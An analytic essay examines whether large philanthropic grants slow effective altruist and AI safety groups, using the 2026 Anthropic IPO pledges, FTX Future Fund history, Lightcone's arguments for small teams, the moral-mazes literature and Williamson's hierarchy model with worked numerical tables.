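# Does large philanthropic funding slow effective altruist and AI safety projects?

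## The claim and the money behind it

Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. They give to causes such as global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. AI safety is the research and policy work meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People in the field try to make AI systems do what their users intend, test them for dangerous abilities, and draft rules for the companies that build them. The two overlap heavily. Effective altruists took up AI safety because they judged it important, tractable and neglected, and the field would probably not exist in its present form without them, according to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

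Many nonprofit groups in both fields depend on a handful of very rich donors. Some insiders think this money slows the groups down. They describe a team of half a dozen that gets a great deal done, receives a large grant, and two years later has thirty staff and a head of operations but gets less done. Other insiders find this story unconvincing, or think something other than the money is to blame. The disagreement used to have little practical importance, since few groups had more money than they could use. That changed in 2026, when these fields stood to receive far more money than they have ever handled, from the stock market wealth of AI companies.

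### Four steps, each open to doubt

"Large funding" here means a gift or grant big enough, relative to the recipient's yearly budget, to change how many people it can employ or how many projects it can run. Half a million dollars is large for a team of four and barely noticeable to a university. The claim about what such funding does is really a chain:

1. Money leads to hiring.
2. Hiring adds bureaucracy, meaning management layers, approvals, reports and meetings that take time from the work itself.
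3. Money also pays for new projects, and these dilute the team's focus: its attention spreads over more aims or projects than it can pursue well.
4. Output falls as a result.

The chain can break at any point. A team may put a grant into salaries, computing power or a reserve and hire nobody. It may hire ten researchers and avoid dilution by keeping them all on one problem. Conversely, six people can spread themselves over nine projects without hiring anyone. A team may also add managers and side projects and still produce more than before, because the new staff add more output than the meetings take away.

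The definitions also need care. A weekly meeting that stops two researchers from running the same experiment takes an hour and may save a month. A third project does not dilute anything if the team can do all three well. Counting managers or projects before and after a grant can therefore show whether their number grew, but not whether anyone got less done.

### What "slower" can mean

Suppose 6 people produce 12 units of work a year, where a unit might be a research paper or an evaluated charity. They receive a large grant, and later 18 people produce 24 units a year. Has the grant slowed them down?

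The team's total output has doubled, but its average output, the amount it produces per person, has dropped from 2 units to 1.33. Marginal output is what the last person or dollar added. The twelve new people added 12 units, an average of 1 each, which is half of what each original member used to produce.

"The team got slower" can therefore mean that total output fell, which is false here, or that average output per person fell, which is true. It can also mean that the added people produce less per person than the original ones did, which is true but may not be a reason to turn the money down. If each person costs $100,000 a year, the original team produced each unit for $50,000 and the expansion produced each of its units for $100,000. A donor deciding whether to fund the expansion should compare that $100,000, rather than the team's average, with the cost of the next best option. The expansion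 is worth funding if the same thing costs $150,000 a unit elsewhere, but not if it costs $60,000.

The same totals could also result from very different situations inside the team. The founders may still produce 2 units each and the newcomers 1, because the founders were exceptional and the newcomers are ordinary. Everyone may now produce 1.33 units because everyone sits in the same meetings. Or the six founders may produce nothing because they have become managers, while the twelve newcomers produce 2 units each, as the founders once did. Output is 24 units in all three cases, but only the last two involve bureaucracy, and an outsider who sees only headcount and output cannot tell which case is true.

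The time it takes to finish a result is separate from total output. Suppose the original team worked on one project at a time and finished one each month. The larger team finishes two a month but has six under way at any moment, so each takes three months. Total output has doubled, but the larger team is slower for someone waiting for one particular result, such as a regulator who needs a test before a law takes effect. A larger team can also deliver a particular result faster. Eighteen people working on one urgent project may finish it sooner than six could, though with less output per person.

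None of this arithmetic accounts for differences in the value of research. One paper can matter more than the next fifty. A team that writes twice as many papers, none as good as its old ones, has arguably produced less. People who complain about growth often seem to have this decline in quality in mind, which is much harder to measure than the number of papers.

### From a poor movement to a rich one

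Effective altruism began without much money. In August 2022, Axios' *Effective altruism* described how it had started about ten years earlier, in late-night conversations among Oxford graduate students, as a grassroots movement whose members gave away most of their earnings. They typically reasoned that if $4,000 spent on mosquito nets or something similar can save a life in Uganda, one ought to send the money there rather than spend it on restaurants.

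Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna changed the scale. The couple set up a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011 to give away Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and they became the largest early donors to GiveWell, which estimates how many lives a charity saves or improves per dollar. Open Philanthropy grew up alongside as the organisation that decided where Good Ventures' money should go. It was paying for AI safety work before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and divided its work into funds by subject, which other wealthy donors can join. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

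*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story (Pollard, 2026), reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. That sum includes funding for global health and animal welfare, so AI safety and effective altruist groups received only part of it. Coefficient Giving is still by far the largest donor in AI safety. In October 2025 it conceded that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked other donors to help correct its blind spots.

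In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became the movement's other major backer, chiefly through a grantmaking body called the FTX Future Fund. That August Axios described effective altruism as "an institutionalized arm of Big Philanthropy", with billionaire donors and six-figure salaries. FTX collapsed later that year. Some charities never received promised grants they had built plans on, and others faced demands to return money already paid. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

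Moskovitz and Tuna's money reached the movement through one institution over more than a decade. Bankman-Fried's was closer to a windfall, arriving suddenly rather than building up through gradual fundraising. Treating the two as the same could mislead anyone studying how large funding affects small teams. So could blaming the damage that followed the FTX collapse on having money, since much of it came from losing money.

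### The size and timing of the 2026 wave

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has unusually close ties to effective altruism. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. She and her brother Dario, the chief executive, have since distanced themselves from the movement, but Transformer still expected effective altruism to have an outsized influence on where Anthropic's staff donate.

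Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced 980 million of them at $83 each the evening before (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market debut, including SpaceX's, which raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Almost all of this money went to the company, and charities have no claim on it. The philanthropic money comes from shares that the founders and staff already owned and from shares that the company has set aside.

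At the offering price, the founders' pledge is worth $112 billion by Pollard's figure, about fourteen times everything Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledge at $37.8 billion. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) and at $88.30 on the next (MarketWatch, 2026, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*). The drop cut the pledge's value by roughly $12 billion, which is also more than Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

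In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's board may add up to 2% more each time the company's value rises by half. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, and Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund is already partly set up, though people still speak of it as planned. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compared the announcement with the registration statement that Anthropic filed eight days later, and found that the company had already transferred the 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each. The company had not yet settled who would run the fund or on what terms. Until it does, Anthropic's board decides what to give and to whom.

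Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees can also pledge shares to charity, and the company adds shares of its own. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company gave three shares for each one that early hires gave, and that about half the staff take part in matching. Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares are dedicated to the public good, counting the founders' pledges, the staff's pledges, the match and the new fund. It gives no breakdown, but the founders' $112 billion is about 7.5% of the $1.5 trillion at which the offering valued the company, and the fund is another 5%. That leaves roughly 7% for the staff and the match. If that estimate is right, the employees' giving could be about as large as the founders', and it would come from thousands of people rather than seven.

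None of these holders can simply sell on the first day. Lock-up agreements, which are contracts that stop insiders from selling for a time after a company lists, cover most of the shares. MarketWatch took this timetable from the prospectus:

| Date | Shares that may come off lock-up | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million | current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
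| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million | holders of locked-up shares generally |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | as above |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | as above |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | as above |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | as above |

Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), and more shares are released after each later earnings report. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027, according to Pollard. Charities may wait even longer because Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor make an irrevocable gift now, take the tax deduction, and choose the recipients later.

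Anthropic is not the only source of this money. The foundation that controls OpenAI owns 26% of the company, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion. One widely read estimate is that the leading American AI firms add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, though whether anyone can spend that much well is a separate question.

Effective altruism and AI safety will probably receive only part of these totals. Anthropic's example of what its fund might address is the effect of AI on workers. At least one co-founder will give to a US government savings scheme for children, if the Treasury Secretary's account is correct. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. Rich people also often give late or little. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to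 empty the safe". Still, the two fields are small enough that a few per cent of the total would transform them.

Funders and charities have started to prepare. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, expecting much more money for such work to follow. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that month that the organisation itself "might grow a lot". But as of early December 2026 most of the new wealth had not reached any team, so nobody can yet observe how it affects them. The evidence has to come from earlier grants, other kinds of charity and research on teams in general.

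### Where the disagreement lies

People in and around these fields take four broad positions. Some blame growth, because more staff need more management, which slows the team. Others worry less about headcount than about abundant money, which they think scatters a team's attention and changes who wants to join. A third group replies that a shortage of money does far more harm than growth, and that talk of too much money distracts from good work that nobody funds. A fourth group thinks the size of a grant matters much less to a team than its terms, such as what the recipient may spend it on, for how long, and with how much reporting.

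People who blame growth and people who fear shortage disagree on three questions of fact. One is whether output per person falls as a team grows. Those who blame growth are right only if it does, while those who fear shortage can accept that it does as long as the added people still produce enough to justify their cost.

When a project slows after a large grant, the grant may be part of the cause or have nothing to do with it. Donors tend to give large grants to teams that have just done something exceptional, and exceptional stretches tend to end with or without a grant. Teams also get older, lose founders and run out of easy problems. If the terms of a grant matter most, two similar teams given grants of the same size on different terms should fare quite differently.

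The last question is whether a team or its funder can avoid the harm, say by hiring slowly, refusing side projects or spreading a gift over several years. If they can, the problem is how large gifts are given and spent, but otherwise some teams would do better to turn down part of the money.

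## Growth adds management and slows the team

People who blame growth usually object to how quickly a grant lets a team hire, not to the money itself. They believe the team grows faster than its members can learn how the others think, that it then needs managers to coordinate it, and that those managers lose touch with the work. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, because each hire can look sensible to the person making it.

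Much of the argument comes from Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early writing on AI safety appeared, and Lighthaven, a roughly 30,000-square-foot campus for conferences and research programmes. Lightcone has deliberately kept its core team small, and its staff have written at length about why.

### When a team outgrows a single conversation

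In an essay against fast growth, a long-standing member of Lightcone's staff wrote that four people who spend a lot of time together, such as a group of founders, can share their reasoning in detail and argue out their differences. With five to about eight people, everyone can still meet, but the meetings get worse. At ten or twelve, no single meeting lets everybody take part, so the team has to split. A larger team needs middle managers.

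These thresholds are one person's impressions, but simple arithmetic suggests why something like them should exist. A team of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with n−1 others and that counts every pair twice. Five people make 10 pairs and 40 people make 780, so a team with eight times the staff has 78 times as many relationships to keep up. Suppose each pair needs fifteen minutes of conversation a week, and everyone works forty hours:

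| Staff | Pairs | Hours each person spends talking | Working hours left, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 195 |
| 12 | 66 | 2.75 | 447 |
| 40 | 780 | 9.75 | 1,210 |
| 80 | 3,160 | 19.75 | 1,620 |
| 120 | 7,140 | 29.75 | 1,230 |

Each new hire reduces how much each person gets done, but the team's total output rises until it has about 80 people, who each spend half the week talking. Total output then falls, reaching zero at 161 people, when talking would take up everyone's whole week.

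Large organisations divide people into teams so that not everyone has to talk to everyone else. Forty people make 780 possible pairs. If they form eight teams of five, each with a lead, only 108 pairs need to talk, 80 inside the teams and 28 among the leads. But news from a member of one team to a member of another then has to pass through two leads. If a tenth of the content is lost at each of the three handovers, 73% of it arrives.

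The formula also counts every conversation that could take place, whether or not the work requires it. Forty people designing one thing together need to talk to one another, while forty people handing out mosquito nets in forty districts may hardly need to. The Lightcone author gives the example of Inkhaven, a writing residency at Lighthaven that fewer than six key people put together. Choosing applicants, recruiting coaches and finding sponsors all depended on the design of the programme, which the organisers could change as they went without a long round of updates. The author guesses that twice as many people would have worked at cross-purposes, but only watched from the sidelines, and also says the organisers were pretty overworked, so one more person might have helped.

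### Changing direction

The author has better evidence for the related claim that small teams find it easier to change their minds. Lightcone's team relaunched LessWrong in 2017 and 2018. After several fairly successful years, its leader, Oliver Habryka, decided that the website was no longer what the community most lacked and that people needed places to meet. All but one of the team's five or six members moved to the new work, which eventually produced Lighthaven. The author doubts that an organisation with twenty or forty software engineers could have done this. Engineers generally don't want to design rooms and manage building contractors, and replacing most of the staff would have been so painful that the organisation would probably have stuck to software.

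This may be the strongest argument that large funding slows AI safety projects. A research group that doesn't yet know which approach works should expect to abandon its first one, but everyone it hires before then has joined to work on that approach. Hiring and expanding at this stage is called premature scaling. A larger staff also leaves the leader less time to ask whether the plan is any good.

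However, money made Lightcone's change of direction possible. Lightcone spent about $6.25 million in one year on renovating the campus, a figure that includes the pay of only two core staff and two contractors. A team can evidently spend a lot of money without adding many staff.

### Why leaders hire anyway

Hiring fast leads to mistakes. The Lightcone author thinks a bad hire does more harm than a good hire does good, and worries most about people who are somewhat bad at their jobs, because they stay long after a leader would have dismissed someone hopeless. They make friends who will object to a dismissal, and they may end up helping to choose the next recruits. Good recruits also take time to absorb how a team works. Lightcone traced something like a site outage to a decision by a job candidate on a work trial, which a fairly new colleague had approved without knowing one of the team's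 basic principles.

The author suggests some reasons why so many leaders hire so quickly, while admitting that they are speculative. Headcount is an easy sign of success, and a company of 1,000 sounds more important than a company of 100, whatever they produce. Managing ten people feels grander than managing two, and larger teams justify larger budgets and better titles. People also find it easier to accept that a colleague earns more for being in charge than for being better at the work, so an organisation that wants to reward its early staff has a reason to hire people for them to manage.

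If these motives are as common as the author thinks, they explain why teams so often spend large grants on staff. Most teams can't afford to act on them, and a grant removes that obstacle. A donor who hears that a team is short of people should perhaps ask what else it has tried to get more done. The author suggests dropping unnecessary requirements, removing bottlenecks, and teaching an existing colleague design before hiring a designer.

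### Lightcone's way of staying flat

Habryka directly manages almost everyone on Lightcone's core team. Lightcone has tried using more middle managers, but now tries to avoid having anyone else manage, so that the others can do their work and Habryka knows what is going on.

Lightcone also has an unusual rule that staff should not delegate work they could not do themselves, unless they really have to or the task is highly specialised. Someone who finds a blocked toilet, for example, should call a plumber, ask how to fix it, and then do the repair. Next time they can leave it to the plumber, because they know how long the job takes and what good work looks like. Lightcone applies the rule to databases and even to lawsuits, where staff are supposed to draft their own defence alongside the lawyer's. It accepts that learning a skill may delay a feature by a week. The rule is meant to prevent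 a problem Habryka says he has seen at organisations of only ten people, where three worked in a department that should not have existed but survived because it controlled something the others needed.

The Lightcone author acknowledges that a flat structure leaves the leader less time for anything else and may make the leader a bottleneck, because people who need decisions from the same person have to wait for each other. A team can therefore slow down because it refused to appoint managers, and from outside this would look much like the slowdown that critics of growth blame on managers. Habryka concedes that there is a decent chance the delegation rule would not work at a larger size, and says larger organisations probably need different principles.

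Lightcone has stayed small but still divides its attention among several projects. During 2025, alongside its work on the forum and the campus, it built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, helped launch a book about AI risk, and made a website for a report on reforming the Democratic Party. It finished that last site within a week, with about three nights of no sleep.

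### Managers who never see the work

The argument so far is that growth leaves a team with less time and flexibility. A more pessimistic version is that layers of management also change what the staff are trying to achieve. *Recursive Middle Manager Hell* (Raemon, 2023) develops this version from the example of a company with two people, a chief executive and someone who makes widgets. (Raemon is the pen name of a member of Lightcone's team, so this is not an independent source.) The executive can see whether the company makes a profit, and the widget maker can see whether the widgets work. A manager placed between them learns about profits and widgets only secondhand, but at least talks to both people.

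As the company grows, it has two managers, who start to talk to each other, and later a second layer of managers above them. The upper managers have no direct knowledge of widgets and can judge the lower ones only by rough signs of progress. The lower managers want to be promoted, so they learn to produce those signs. With three layers of middle management, the people in the middle layer never talk to anyone who deals directly with a real problem. They can adjust the figures without much risk because nobody nearby can check them.

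The "recursive" part is that people who put their careers first tend to rise and then choose whom to promote, usually people like themselves. The next generation of staff learns that the job is to do things that look valuable. The generation after that learns to pretend to do them, and eventually this becomes so normal that nobody thinks of it as pretending. Raemon treats each stage as a separate hypothesis that a reader could accept or reject without the others.

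The evidence is a handful of anecdotes. A manager at Google told an employee that a new project would look good for the employee's career, but didn't mention whether it was worth doing. At Spotify, Raemon and someone in another office discovered they were building overlapping tools for managing staff permissions. Raemon easily found reasons why the other person's tool should be dropped. Both kept working for about another year, and neither ever really finished their tool. At an effective altruist organisation, an office manager asked Raemon to stop mentioning logistical problems in a shared channel because a superior might see them, and the organisation took several months to deal with the matter.

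Raemon thinks effective altruist and AI safety groups are especially vulnerable. A widget company that deceives itself will eventually notice that nobody is buying widgets, but a group trying to make future AI systems safe has no such signal, and some of its research may even speed up the dangerous technology. Raemon asks readers to imagine the Spotify tool as a research programme of that kind, with a whole organisation finding reasons to continue it. Raemon accepts that large organisations are sometimes appropriate for doing a reasonably simple thing at scale, but argues that growth reduces a group's ability to think, which is most of what these groups have to offer.

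### Where the idea of the maze came from

Raemon was distilling a longer argument by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In his book-length series *Immoral Mazes*, which he condensed in *Mazes Sequence Summary* (2020), Zvi argues that competition between managers drives the problem. Past a certain level, everyone assumes that all the candidates for promotion are competent, so promotion goes to those who give up the most for it, including hobbies, family and any wish to make a good product. Once enough of them are in charge, they treat other people's outside loyalties as a weakness. Zvi thinks an organisation in this state rarely recovers, and that the world improves mainly because new organisations replace ones like it.

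*Protecting Large Projects Against Mazedom*, also by Zvi (2020), therefore recommends doing fewer things, staying smaller and having as few levels of hierarchy as possible. In Zvi's view, a new undertaking that can stand on its own should usually become a separate organisation, and even a well-run group should expect to start again from time to time. But when asked, in effect, what a donor with several hundred million dollars should do, Zvi suggests paying for a complete set of alternative institutions where people could get things done without playing these games.

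Both writers draw on the sociologist Robert Jackall, who studied managers at large American corporations in the 1980s to find out how bureaucracy shapes moral consciousness (*Moral Mazes Redux*, Jackall 2009). *Moral mazes* (Jackall 1988) describes superiors who push details downwards partly to avoid knowing about them. A boss asks for a subordinate's best thinking on a problem, replies that the subordinate can surely do better, and repeats this until the subordinate has worked out the solution the boss wanted, so the boss never has to learn what it will involve. Jackall also said in an interview (Laroche and Jackall 2006) that big corporations have no system for tracking credit and blame, so both go to whoever happens to be nearby when something turns out well or badly.

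Jackall's main sites were a chemical company owned by a conglomerate, a large textile firm and a large public relations firm. A charity that has grown from six people to thirty has little in common with the first two, and Jackall had not done extensive fieldwork in decentralised organisations. But one example in the interview fits research institutes fairly well, and it shows that removing management layers doesn't guarantee fewer meetings. At a supposedly self-governing organisation of highly trained professionals, the chief executive kept setting up committees in response to complaints, thanked them for their reports, and moved on to the next crisis with new committees. Most of the recommendations were quietly dropped. The organisation looked democratic, but the chief executive and a small circle still ran it, and the committee work continued.

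### Goals that are hard to measure

Weak feedback separates these fields from most of the businesses in the examples. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted organisations by whether an outsider can observe what their staff do and what they achieve. The US Social Security Administration posts cheques, so anyone can check both. Outsiders can watch an army train in peacetime, but they can't tell whether the training was any good until there is a war. Relief agencies have visible results, but their work is complicated and different every time. Wilson used the term "coping" organisations for those whose work and results are both hard to observe. He had government policy bodies in mind, but much AI policy and safety work probably fits the category too.

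An effective altruist with graduate training in this literature has applied Wilson's scheme to the movement. Managers who can't observe the work or its results have to trust their staff to want the right things. Founders can do that when they choose four colleagues they know well. As an organisation grows, it takes in people with habits from elsewhere, such as academics who chase citations or policy analysts who prefer conclusions that are easy to defend. Once it is large enough, managers will need to give staff less discretion, and they will control what they can see, which is whether people followed the procedure. Drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration follow procedure to protect themselves from blame, even when it gets in the way of a proper investigation.

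This is a good argument for growing carefully but a weaker one for staying small. The same writer points out that many recruits to effective altruist groups already share the mission, so these groups need less supervision than a business of the same size. A group of five can go wrong unnoticed as easily as a group of fifty if it can't measure its results and has no control over its process. Splitting into small organisations, as Zvi advises, still leaves a coordination problem. Eight groups of five have to avoid running the same experiment, and eight teams inside one organisation can sometimes do that with less effort.

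### A model of what each level costs

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that orders travelling down a hierarchy and reports travelling up it can become more distorted as the hierarchy gets taller. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and what began as an owl ended as a recognisable cat. Williamson added that leaders also have limited attention. A leader who already works full time can follow a new department only by knowing less about the old ones.

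Because each level distorts what it receives from the last, the losses multiply. If 90% of the leader's instructions reach the managers intact, and 95% of those reach the workers, the workers receive 85.5%. Williamson's formula for output, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) restate it in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, is

Q = θ(αs)ⁿ⁻¹

Here n is the number of levels in the hierarchy and s is the span of control, the number of people who report directly to each manager. The share of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's aims is α, which is always below 1. The constant θ converts work into output and can be set to 1. Only the sⁿ⁻¹ people at the bottom level produce anything.

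With α at 0.9 and a span of five, the model gives these results:

| Levels | Managers | Producing staff | Total staff | Output | Output per head | Output per added person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 | |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 31 | 20.25 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 31 | 125 | 156 | 91.1 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

As the staff grows from six to 156, total output grows twentyfold, but output per head falls by more than a fifth. The managers' own lack of output explains little of the fall, since their share of the staff rises only from 17% to 20%. Most of it comes from losses between levels, which reduce the share of producers' work that serves the leader's aims from 90% to 73%.

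The model gives little support to the stronger claim that a team gets less done in total after it grows. Each new level multiplies output by αs, so with a span of five, the total falls only if α is below 0.2. Growth might lower α throughout the organisation, for example if the team hired in a rush. But α would have to drop from 0.9 to about 0.42 before 31 people produced less than the original six. A drop that large would require a breakdown in cooperation, far beyond the effect of too many meetings.

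Williamson focused on a different result, that an organisation has a best size. Suppose everyone earns the same salary and a unit of output is worth 1.7 salaries. Growing from 6 people to 31 is worthwhile, because each added person produces 0.63 units, worth 1.07 salaries. Growing from 31 to 156 is not, because each added person produces 0.57 units, worth 0.96 salaries. Unlike a firm, which can look up what its output sells for, a charity or research group has to guess what its output is worth, and someone who wants to expand will tend to guess high.

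The same formula gives a rough argument for Lightcone's flat structure. Twenty-five people who all report to one leader produce 25α, compared with 20.25 if there are five managers between them and the leader. The flat structure saves five salaries, and it also produces more if the leader can keep α above 0.81 while managing twenty-five people, which depends on the leader and the work.

The model assumes a loss at every level, so the decline it predicts isn't evidence that output per head falls in real teams. The figures of 0.9 and five are illustrations, and real organisations don't lose the same share at each level. Williamson also assumed that the gains from specialising had already run out, which is rarely true of a team of six. If the best researcher on such a team also does the accounts, hiring an accountant could easily raise output per head.

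Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn tried to show something more drastic, that every organisation eventually becomes impossible to control. They simulated a boss and a worker who misunderstand each other slightly at every exchange. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly within 100 rounds of decisions, and the other two runs failed when continued for longer. But an earlier version of the simulation produced no collapse until they added the assumption that poor requests for information bring back disproportionately poor answers, which they modelled by raising the quality of the request to the power of 1.2. They defend that assumption with Bartlett's experiments, and admit that the model proves nothing.

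The size of existing firms suggests that any limit on growth is very high. When Canbäck researched the 2002 doctoral thesis *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. This is consistent with the kind of limit Williamson described, but it is almost no help in deciding whether a group of thirty should hire another person.

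### Replies from people who have worked in hierarchies

Raemon's essay drew many replies from people with long experience of management, who disagreed with one another. One had worked for roughly ten years at a firm that grew from 3,000 to 10,000 staff, and saw little of the decay that Raemon describes. This manager thought most managers there did reasonable things because they were reasonable people and office politics was too much work. The manager did recognise smaller problems, such as a colleague declining to help the business because it would have meant some personal loss. A senior software engineer at Google thought the work that earned good ratings there was, on the whole, valuable. But a former middle manager at Google reported that coaching a team to do better work did nothing for a manager's career, because nobody higher up could tell who had caused the improvement.

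Another person who replied had more than ten years of middle management experience in organisations of over 1,000 people. This manager accepted that the anecdotes were realistic but thought Raemon had overlooked what middle managers are for. Suppose the people who make a widget want it blue because blue is easier, marketing wants it red because red sells, and logistics wants it smaller so that it stacks. None of them can settle the matter alone, and it is too minor for the chief executive, so a manager has to weigh the three preferences. Two of the teams will probably conclude that managers have no idea what they are talking about. On this account, some complaints about bureaucracy come from people whose team lost a decision of this kind. The manager also warned against delaying the appointment of middle managers once an organisation needs them.

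Another objection was that if large companies were as dysfunctional as Raemon suggests, their products should be getting worse, yet laptops and medicines keep improving. Defenders of the maze theory answer that a cautious hierarchy can still deliver modest improvements, and that large companies often put their most ambitious projects in semi-independent units, as Google did with Google Brain. That may be right, but it weakens the claim that such organisations carry on mainly through inertia. The objection is weaker for AI safety than for laptops, because customers will stop buying a company's bad laptops, while no one puts similar pressure on a bad research agenda.

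Raemon's mechanism also needs three layers of middle management, or five levels in all, to reach full strength. That takes 781 staff if five people report to each manager, and 121 if only three do. A grant that expands a team from six people to thirty adds one layer. Some of the damage doesn't depend on the number of layers. The office manager who hid problems needed only one superior to hide them from, and Lightcone's arguments about shared understanding and changing direction apply well before a team reaches thirty. But a team of thirty is more likely to suffer from clumsy meetings and a plan it can no longer change than from careerists who have forgotten the organisation's purpose.

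The size of these effects is unknown. Raemon calls the arguments "pretty abstract and handwavy", though good enough to make the hypothesis a serious one, and thinks it fair for people to rely more on their own experience of organisations. Raemon also thinks some serious research might be worthwhile to find out how reliably these problems appear and how large they are, and asks anyone who runs a company or hires people what evidence would persuade them.

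## Abundant money scatters attention and changes who joins

Even in a team that never hires a manager, abundant money may weaken the pressure to choose between projects, attract people who mainly want the money, and make everyone reluctant to displease the donor. Effective altruists argued about these effects in the spring of 2022, soon after Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune became available, and again in late 2025, when Anthropic's staff began to look like the next source of money.

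### The FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's main grantmaking body opened to the public at the end of February 2022. In FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*, its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. They were especially keen on projects that could grow to a massive size. By mid-June, according to a progress update from the FTX Future Fund (2022), they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, through three routes:

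| Route | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |

The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to award largely on their own judgment. Its staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. Speed sometimes mattered, as when a law student who had to answer a law firm's job offer chose to work on biosecurity instead because a regrantor got a grant approved within a day.

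The fund's 41 largest awards, each $500,000 or more, made up $109 million of the $132 million. The 119 awards under $50,000, many of them to students and people changing careers, totaled about $2 million. The staff thought regranting had gone better than expected and that few of the grants looked wasteful, but they were judging their own work after less than four months.

How much the fund actually paid out is less clear. By September its website listed $160 million in committed grants and about $32 million more from regrantors, some of it in instalments over several years. *Future Fund*, the entry in the movement's online forum, puts the lifetime total at around $100 million. These figures are consistent if about half the promised money was never paid, as one outside observer guessed.

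The new money made many people in the movement uneasy. Young had lived for several years on about $12,000 a year, and found it surreal to be able to apply for a salary five times as high (*I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, 2022). *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an essay from late 2025, lists several other popular posts from those months, including warnings by George Rosenfeld, Ben Kuhn and Theo Hawking, and a longer piece by the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped run the Future Fund.

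### Projects that nobody has to drop

A team that can afford only two of the five projects it wants to run has to argue about which two matter most. With plenty of slack, meaning money or staff time beyond what current work requires, it can skip the argument and start all five.

Money can pay for contractors and equipment, but not for more of the leader's attention. Suppose a leader has 40 hours a week for projects, and each project needs at least 12 of them to stay on course. If new funding takes the team from two projects to five, the leader's time for each falls from 20 hours to 8. If a project with enough attention is worth 10 units and a neglected one is worth 3, total output falls from 20 units to 15. These numbers are invented, but they show how extra money can reduce total output, not just output per person. In Williamson's model of hierarchy, a fall in total output is very unlikely.

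MacAskill also worried that a mediocre charity, unlike an unprofitable company, can survive for as long as donors support it, even if its staff would do more good elsewhere. He thought donors were generally aware of this, and praised No Lean Season, a development charity that shut down after a randomised trial found less benefit than its staff had hoped. But when someone in the debate asked which AI safety organisations had found it harder to raise money because of poor results, the person who answered gave one example and said the others were not public.

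Funding a cause can also make it harder to drop later. The money creates careers in the cause, and people with those careers hear more arguments for it than against it. Another effective altruist thinks this affects sincere people too, because expertise naturally turns into advocacy. A team may then keep a project going mainly because the people who could end it have spent years on it.

An outsider could look for this kind of dilution by counting how many projects a team closes for each one it opens, or by asking senior staff how many hours they spend on the project they consider most important. The Future Fund did fairly well by the first measure. It had plenty of money but was short of time, and within four months it had discontinued several forms for collecting ideas and put off any repeat of its open call, because it judged that its other activities produced more than twice as much value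 per hour of staff time.

### People who come for the money

*The Vultures Are Circling* (CitizenTen, 2022) warned that word of easy grants had spread, though it said the problem had "yet to become an actual problem". Its pseudonymous author had heard people boast that they only had to pretend to care about a cause, and knew of online groups that discussed how to game applications. When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen conceded that it was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to". CitizenTen still supported risky grants, including those to young people, and opposed tests of loyalty to the movement.

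Even good grantmakers can end up funding many insincere applicants if easy money attracts enough of them. Suppose grantmakers accept half of sincere applicants and a tenth of insincere ones. With 200 sincere applicants and 20 insincere ones, they accept 100 and 2, so about 2% of grants go to insincere applicants. If rumours of easy money raise the number of insincere applicants to 1,000, grantmakers with the same acceptance rates accept 100 of each, and half the grants go to insincere applicants.

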